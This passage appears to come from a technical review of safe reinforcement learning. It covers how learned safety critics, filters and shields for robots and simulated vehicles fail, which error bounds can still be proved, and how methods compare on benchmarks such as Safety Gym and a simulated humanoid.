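*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) adds a limit on expected cost during exploration. Huang, Yang and Liang point out that an agent with no prior information cannot guarantee that it will stay within the limit, so their agent starts from a known safe policy. It then repeatedly selects the policy with the most uncertain outcome among those it can show to be safe. Once its model is accurate enough, the agent can plan for any reward and any new cost limit that leaves some slack. This takes no more data, up to constant factors, than the best comparable methods without a safety limit.

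This result depends on the limit being an average. With a limit of 0.05, the warehouse robot can drive fast in up to half of its runs if it takes the long route in the rest. It can therefore collect data on "fast" without exceeding the limit, although it will sometimes do damage. An almost-sure constraint would not allow any fast runs.

Experiments show that a safety part can help with a second task, but they do not confirm that it takes few episodes to learn. In the navigation test by Castellano and colleagues, learning the barrier took 40 times as many episodes as training the plain agent. Even if the barrier let the robot learn each new task with no further training, it would take 40 such tasks to save as many episodes as the barrier required. A much shorter barrier phase might have been enough, but the experiment did not test one.

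*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) tested whether an agent could reuse a learned representation of safety between two simulated robot tasks, pressing buttons and reaching goals. The representation was an input to the agent's policy and was not used to block actions. When the agent learned the second task's policy from scratch, a frozen representation made learning more efficient and brought the agent within its safety limit sooner. When the agent carried over the policy as well, training the representation further worked better than freezing it, so the representation was useful but not ideal for the new task.

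A policy trained to be safe on several tasks has no separate safety part to carry over to new tasks. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) studies agents that imitate a teacher on some tasks and then face others. In its theory, the agent can match the teacher perfectly on every training task, so the analysis focuses on what happens on new ones.

*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, tested the opposite order. Agents learned a difficult task without constraints for the first half of training, and a safe learning algorithm then trained the resulting policy for the second half. The results varied widely between environments and algorithms. In one environment, all but one method exceeded the cost limit after the switch, which suggests that a policy trained for reward alone can be hard to make safe later.

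## Guarantees and test results with neural networks

The bounds in the last section, like most of the convergence proofs before them, assume that the agent stores a separate value for every state and action. Tasks with continuous states or dozens of sensor readings need a neural network instead. Correcting a network's estimate for one state changes its estimates for others, so most of the theorems no longer apply directly. How safe the agent remains depends on the kinds of error the networks make and whether something outside them limits the consequences of those errors.

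### How a safety critic goes wrong

A network learns by reducing the gap between its output and a target. If the target is minus infinity, the gap is always infinite, so a deep version of the hard barrier has to use a finite number or a class label instead. In Feasible Policy Iteration, Yang and colleagues use a network whose output always lies between 0 and 1. These bounds also prevent the very large errors that can build up when a network learns from its own estimates.

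In a table, one accident marks an action as unsafe forever, but a network trained on finite targets averages accidents with harmless outcomes. If "slow" does damage in 2% of the warehouse robot's runs, the network's output for it settles near 0.02. Feasible Policy Iteration treats any value below 0.1 as feasible, so it would permit "slow" even though an almost-sure constraint forbids it. Yang and colleagues designed the method for deterministic tasks, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. Even in those tasks, a network can average over similar states that differ in safety.

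The effect of an error also depends on which feasibility function the network estimates. For a car that can delay an unavoidable collision by at most 40 steps, the constraint decay function with a discount factor of 0.99 is 0 in every feasible state and at least 0.67 in every infeasible one. The network must be wrong by more than 0.57 to accept an infeasible state. The large gap between feasible and infeasible values may help explain why Feasible Policy Iteration had no violations on small tasks. If the car can delay the collision by up to 200 steps, the value in an infeasible state may be as low as 0.13, and an error of 0.04 is enough for the network to accept that state.

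The safety value has no such gap, because it passes smoothly through zero at the edge of the feasible region. Suppose a critic's estimate is half a metre too low for the car 10 metres from the wall, which can brake at 2 metres per second squared. Speeds up to 6.48 metres per second then count as safe, when the true limit is 6.32. At 6.48, the car hits the wall at 1.4 metres per second even if it brakes fully. A designer can guard against such small errors by requiring a safety margin. Discounting also shifts the edge in the unsafe direction, and more training does not correct this shift.

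Critics are also unreliable in situations missing from their training data. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters for a safety filter built entirely from networks. A critic estimates the safety value of each action, a backup policy searches for the safest action, and a third network corrects the task policy's proposals. During training, the agent sometimes follows the backup policy so that the critic's training data includes the results. Without this data, the share of safe runs fell from 100% to 84% on a simple braking task, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points between training runs. On a simulated driving task, it fell from 100% to 97.7%.

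As with recorded data, the minimum over actions in the Bellman equation makes such errors worse. Suppose all 100 actions in a state lead to a violation and have a true safety value of 0.5, and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.2. The lowest of the 100 estimates is then about 0 on average, so the state looks roughly feasible.

Underestimates can also spread to earlier states. A state looks feasible if just one action seems to lead somewhere safe, so the error can spread to every state from which the agent could reach the misjudged one. With a discount factor of 0.99, about 60% of the error can remain 50 steps earlier. Overestimates spread less easily because the agent can choose a different action.

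New experience can correct an estimate that is too low, because the agent may enter the state and violate the constraint, which gives the critic data to learn from. An estimate that is too high may persist, because the filter keeps the agent away and the critic gets no data showing that the state is safe.

### When a safe policy has to jump

Even with a perfect critic, a policy network may be unable to represent any safe policy. Zou and colleagues (2024) call this problem policy bifurcation. Suppose a car is approaching a pillar, and its steering command ranges from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). From the left edge of the road, the car can only pass on the left, which takes a command of −0.5 or less. From the right edge, it can only pass on the right, which takes a command of 0.5 or more.

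A standard policy network is a continuous function of the car's position. If its output is −0.5 at the left edge and 0.5 at the right edge, it must be zero somewhere in between, and a car that starts there drives straight into the pillar. Training can narrow the strip of starting positions that lead to a collision but cannot remove it. If the output changes by at most 10 per metre, the strip is at least 10 centimetres wide, so at least 5% of runs end in a collision when starting positions are spread evenly over 2 metres. A table avoids the problem because neighbouring entries can differ by any amount.

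A policy can also avoid the strip by generating several candidate actions and choosing one, since the choice can switch abruptly from left to right. FOCAL, the offline method of Keswani and colleagues, can switch this way because it uses its critics to choose among candidate actions.

A filter can also produce the jump. If it picks the safe steering command closest to the policy's proposal, its output switches from −0.5 to 0.5 when the proposal crosses zero. FAITH replaces the search for the closest safe command with a continuous network, so the policy and filter together are still continuous and the strip remains.

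*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* proves that its policy network and filter together can approximate any continuous policy the filter permits, but the proof does not cover discontinuous policies. If the filter's learned backup policy is continuous, the simulated runs from the strip hit the pillar, so the filter keeps the car out of those states. The agent stays safe but loses part of the feasible region.

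### What can still be proved

In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) prove a bound that includes the networks' errors. In in-context reinforcement learning, the network's weights stay fixed after training, and the agent adapts to a new task by using its earlier episodes as input. The agent has a cost budget for each episode, and $B_t$ is the amount left at step $t$. Several critics predict future cost, and the shield uses the highest prediction, $Q^+(z_t,a_t)$, where $z_t$ is the network's internal summary of the state and history.

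An action's margin is the remaining budget minus its predicted cost. If $M_{t+1}$ is the best margin available at the next step, the theorem states that

$$M_{t+1} \ge B_t - Q^+(z_t,a_t) - \Delta_t - L\varepsilon$$

The agent also has a model that predicts the next summary, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in that prediction. $L$ limits how quickly the critic's output can change with the summary. The Bellman error $\Delta_t$ is how far $Q^+(z_t,a_t)$ falls short of the cost at this step plus the lowest predicted cost from the model's next summary.

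The proof has three steps:

1. The next margin is the current budget, minus the cost just incurred, minus the lowest cost the critic predicts from the actual next summary.
2. Using the model's next summary instead changes that prediction by at most $L\varepsilon$.
3. The cost just incurred plus the prediction from the model's summary is at most $Q^+(z_t,a_t) + \Delta_t$.

Suppose the remaining budget is 10 and the predicted cost is 7, so the margin is 3. If the prediction error contributes 0.5 and the Bellman error 0.2, the next margin is at least 2.3. If the errors are the same size at every step, the guaranteed margin is below zero after five steps, even if the agent always chooses the action with the largest margin. Kwon and colleagues extend the result to whole episodes, again with explicit error terms.

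They also acknowledge that the theorem does not guarantee that the deployed agent is safe. Their main version of the shield only makes risky actions less likely, multiplying an action's weight by $e^{-x}$ if its predicted cost exceeds the budget by $x$. If the shield samples eight candidate actions, one within the budget and seven that exceed it by 3, the agent still chooses one of those seven about 26% of the time.

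Zhang and colleagues prove a bound for states where no action looks safe. Their filter is trained to minimise

$$\|a-a_0\|^2 + \lambda\max\{0,\ Q_h(s,a)+\delta\}$$

where $a_0$ is the proposed action, $Q_h$ the learned safety value and $\delta$ a safety margin. If no action meets the safety condition, the exact minimiser has a predicted worst violation at most $D^2/\lambda$ above the lowest possible, where $D$ is the largest distance between two actions. This is because choosing the safest action would add at most $D^2$ to the first term. The bound concerns the critic's prediction, so it does not limit the actual violation if the critic is wrong. Zhang and colleagues also apply the theorem of Oh and colleagues that a perfect filter preserves the best safe return, but they claim no formal guarantee for the trained networks.

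A designer can also estimate a policy's risk from test runs. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses sampling-based bounds. In the simplest case, a fixed policy completes $N$ independent runs without a violation. With confidence $1-\delta$, its probability of a violation in a run is then at most

$$1-\delta^{1/N} \approx \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}$$

If a policy has no violations in 1,000 test runs, the upper limit on its probability of a violation per run is about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If the designer tests 100 policies this way and keeps one that had no violations, the limit rises to about 0.76%, because testing more policies makes it more likely that a risky one passes by luck. No finite number of runs can show that the probability is zero. These limits apply to later use only if the test conditions match it.

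The next table compares the guarantees of the main approaches.

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrange multiplier | Best return within an average cost limit | Some policy stays strictly below the limit; a flexible policy class | After convergence, sometimes only for a mixture of policies |
| Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization | Penalized problem has the same optimum as the constrained one | The penalty is at least the optimal multiplier | At the optimum |
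| Assured Q-learning | No damage once the barrier is complete | Finitely many states and actions; the agent can try every pair | After a finite expected number of trials |
| Sauté RL | Total cost within the budget with probability one | An infinite penalty and an exact optimum | After training |
| Feasible Policy Iteration | The policy's feasible region never shrinks and becomes complete | Finitely many states, deterministic transitions, exact values | Each new policy is safe wherever the last one was |
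| Shield computed from a model | The agent never breaks the safety rule | A correct model of possible transitions | From the first training step |
| Filter with a certified base set | Any task policy stays safe | An exact deterministic model and a start in the certified region | From the first step of task training |
| FAITH | The best safe return remains achievable | A perfect filter | Not guaranteed for trained networks |
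| Latent Q-Barrier | A limit on the margin lost in one step | A smooth critic and bounded prediction error | After training |
| Test runs without a violation | An upper limit on the violation rate | Independent runs under the conditions of later use | For the tested policy only |

The shield and the filter with a certified base set are the only methods in the table that guarantee safety from the first training step. Both rely on a known model rather than on the accuracy of a learned value function.

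### Tests that count every violation

Yang and colleagues tested Feasible Policy Iteration on four Safety Gym tasks, in which a point robot or a car must reach a goal, or push a box to it, while avoiding hazards. They trained each method three times and reported the results only as learning curves. Their method kept violations near zero, with returns similar to or higher than those of four baselines. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) was highly unsafe on three of the tasks, and soft actor-critic (SAC) with a multiplier was highly unsafe on the two point-robot tasks.

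The underlying learning algorithm can strongly affect such comparisons. On Yang and colleagues' smaller quadrotor task, SAC with a multiplier violated the constraint in 9% of runs, while proximal policy optimization (PPO) with a multiplier violated it in every run. Feasible Policy Iteration also uses SAC, so the SAC baseline is the fairer comparison. Yang and colleagues don't state the baselines' cost limits or how they tuned the baselines, so some of the difference could come from those choices.

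*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* used ten training runs per method and 1,000 test runs per trained policy. It tested the methods compared earlier, plus a small fixed penalty, CPO and the shielding method MPS. The table shows how often each method stayed safe and how far its worst run went past the lane edge or the ceiling.

| Method | Lane: safe runs | Lane: worst excess | Loop: safe runs | Loop: worst excess |
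|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter with learned backup | 100% | 0 m | 100% | 0 m |
| MPS | 97.8% | 0.67 m | 100% | 0 m |
| Large fixed penalty | 100% | 0 m | 99.9% | 0.004 m |
| Small fixed penalty | 1.8% | 8.12 m | 47.3% | 0.62 m |
| SAC with a multiplier | 30.0% | 1.03 m | 58.6% | 1.79 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 76.94 m | 70.0% | 2.41 m |

The fixed penalty produced anything from almost no safe runs to nearly complete safety, depending on its size. Even when MPS was fully safe, its position error in the loop was 1.99 metres, compared with 0.59 metres for the filter with a learned backup. The multiplier's results varied unpredictably between training runs. In the loop, the middle half of its training runs averaged 64% safety, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 100%.

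The filter had the advantage of an exact model of the vehicle's motion, which the multiplier method lacked. Its backup policy also needed separate training, but this took only 14 minutes for the lane task, compared with more than four hours for the task policy. The multiplier's cost limit was zero, so the test covers only strict limits.

Zhang and colleagues compared FAITH mostly with methods that also aim for safety at every step. In their simplest task, a point on a line had to stay within 1 unit of the centre, but the reward was highest 2 units away. FAITH stayed safe in all runs from feasible starts, and its return was −220.6, close to the −219.4 of an analytically optimal controller. From 350 starts where a violation was unavoidable, FAITH's average worst violation matched the optimal controller's. PPO with a fixed penalty of 100 did equally well from those starts.

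A reachability-based Lagrangian method varied widely between its three training runs on this task. On Car-Circle, a Safety Gym driving task, FAITH again had no violations, while every baseline had some. For each method, Zhang and colleagues selected the safest of three versions saved late in training and tested it on new runs. This treated the methods equally, but the results are for selected policies rather than typical ones.

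FAITH's safety depended strongly on its penalty weight, $\lambda$. On the simple task, 99.99% of runs were safe with half the usual maximum weight, but only 0.01% were safe with a quarter of it. A threshold like this is expected because the filter corrects an action all the way to the safe boundary only if the penalty outweighs the term that discourages moving the action that far. On Car-Circle, a quarter of the maximum weight still kept 95.3% of runs safe, so the weight needed depends on the task.

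In another test, Zhang and colleagues replaced the filter network with a search over 1,025 sampled actions and kept the same policy and critic. The search took 18 times as long and lowered the share of safe runs on Car-Circle from 100% to 96.9%. Safety may have dropped because the search picks the accepted action closest to the proposal, which is often near the boundary, where a small critic error can make an unsafe action look safe.

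The largest test used a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to keep every part of its body out of a protected area, such as the space around a person. In one task it walked at a given velocity, and in the other it also received a push at the start. The main baseline was a control barrier function based on a simplified model of the robot, with a gain that sets how quickly the robot may approach the area. Each result covers 4,096 test runs.

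| Method | Walking: safe runs | Walking: return | Push: safe runs | Push: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 |
| Barrier, gain 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 116 |
| Barrier, gain 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 | 83.35% | 116 |
| Barrier, gain 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 |

In the walking task, FAITH had about 2 unsafe runs, compared with about 12 for the barrier with the same return. After a push, it had only 38 fewer unsafe runs than the safest barrier, which could easily be chance, and its return was 31% lower. FAITH lets the robot fall away from the protected area, which counts as safe but lowers the reward for walking.

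Zhang and colleagues left the other baselines, including the Lagrangian one, out of the humanoid tests because those baselines performed poorly, so readers cannot compare their humanoid results. The reported spread reflects variation between test runs, not between training runs. In demonstrations, a real robot both recovered its balance and fell away from boxes that stood in for a person, but the team did not measure failure rates.

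### Tests that count average cost

Keswani and colleagues tested FOCAL on 26 offline tasks, with three training runs per task and 20 test runs for each policy. The benchmark counts a policy as safe if its average cost per run is at most 10 or 5, depending on the simulator. Of the eight methods, only FOCAL and FISOR met the limit on every task. Both estimate whether the agent can avoid all violations. The table gives average normalised return followed by normalised cost, where 1 is the limit.

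| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL | 0.47, 0.39 | 0.54, 0.17 | 0.35, 0.70 |
| FISOR | 0.33, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.10 | 0.36, 0.25 |
| LSPC | 0.49, 1.29 | 0.43, 0.32 | 0.59, 1.22 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 0.61, 3.65 | 0.63, 2.09 | 0.25, 1.45 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.52, 12.58 | 0.71, 10.63 | 0.59, 7.48 |

LSPC and FOCAL generate actions with the same kind of network. The Constrained Decision Transformer takes a target return and a target cost as inputs, and BCQ-Lag uses a Lagrange multiplier.

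FOCAL earned more reward than FISOR on 16 tasks and less on 9, including 6 of the 9 MetaDrive driving tasks. On one driving task, its average cost was 94% of the limit, or 4.7 per run. Even a method designed to avoid violations can therefore meet the benchmark's limit and still produce them.

The same criterion can also favour methods that use their cost allowance. On a swimming task, LSPC earned a return of 0.62 with a normalised cost of 0.62, while FOCAL had no cost but earned a return of only 0.13.

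The baselines' results also vary between papers. Tayal and colleagues tested FISOR and BCQ-Lag on what appear to be the same walking-robot tasks as Keswani and colleagues. On Walker2D, FISOR's return was 0.09 in Tayal's tests and 0.57 in Keswani's. BCQ-Lag's normalised cost on that task was 3.50 in one paper and 0.00 in the other, so it counts as unsafe in one and safe in the other. On Ant, EpiFlow and FOCAL both earned a return of 0.81 with no cost, but EpiFlow scored higher than FISOR in one paper and FOCAL scored lower than FISOR in the other. Small differences between methods tested in separate papers are therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

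Kwon and colleagues made a more direct comparison by adding their shield to SCARED, an in-context agent trained with a Lagrangian method. They trained both versions for the same number of epochs and tested them on 100 new tasks in each of five environments. In a grid task, the shield raised the average return from 0.62 to 0.90 and lowered the cost from 1.66 to 0.87. On Ant, the return rose from 248 to 324, and the cost fell from 1.34 to 0.34.

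In two navigation tasks, the shielded agent initially had higher cost and return than the unshielded agent, but its cost fell below the unshielded agent's within the first three episodes. On HalfCheetah, the shield reduced cost by 81% but also reduced return by 39%. Its model made the largest prediction errors there, which Kwon and colleagues suggest may have made the shield too cautious. The shield's networks trained alongside the policy and shared part of its network, so some of the gains may come from better learned features rather than blocking risky actions.

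When Kwon and colleagues varied the cost budget, the shielded agent's average cost stayed within most budgets. It exceeded the budget only when the budget was close to zero, where a small prediction error is enough to break the limit. A separate safety check can therefore also help keep average cost within a limit.

### Differences that recur across papers

Multiplier methods were less reliable under strict limits than the best separate safety mechanisms in tests by Yang and colleagues, by Zhang and colleagues, and in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*. These papers used different tasks and algorithms, so one badly tuned baseline is unlikely to explain the difference. The results provide little evidence about limits on average cost. None of the comparisons included Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization, which penalizes only the average cost above the limit and is therefore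 not designed to achieve zero violations.

Policies trained with large fixed penalties were almost fully safe in the lane and loop tasks. In the simple braking task, one large penalty matched FAITH from states where a violation was unavoidable. These results fit the theory of Massiani and colleagues for deterministic transitions. However, safe policies trained with a large penalty had higher tracking errors, and none of these tests included rare random damage, which would require a much larger penalty.

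Training the task policy with its filter in place also helped in more than one test. When Zhang and colleagues trained the policy without the filter and added it afterwards, the return on Car-Circle fell from 19.2 to 9.0, and the share of safe runs from 100% to 98.4%. Adding the filter late also worsened tracking in the quadrotor test described earlier, though every run remained safe.

The number of training runs limits how reliable these methods have been shown to be. If all three trained policies are safe, the sampling bound on the share of training runs that would produce an unsafe policy is still 63%, at 95% confidence. With ten safe policies out of ten, the bound is 26%. Testing each policy thousands of times gives a better estimate of that policy's risk, but provides little evidence about whether the next training run will produce a safe one.
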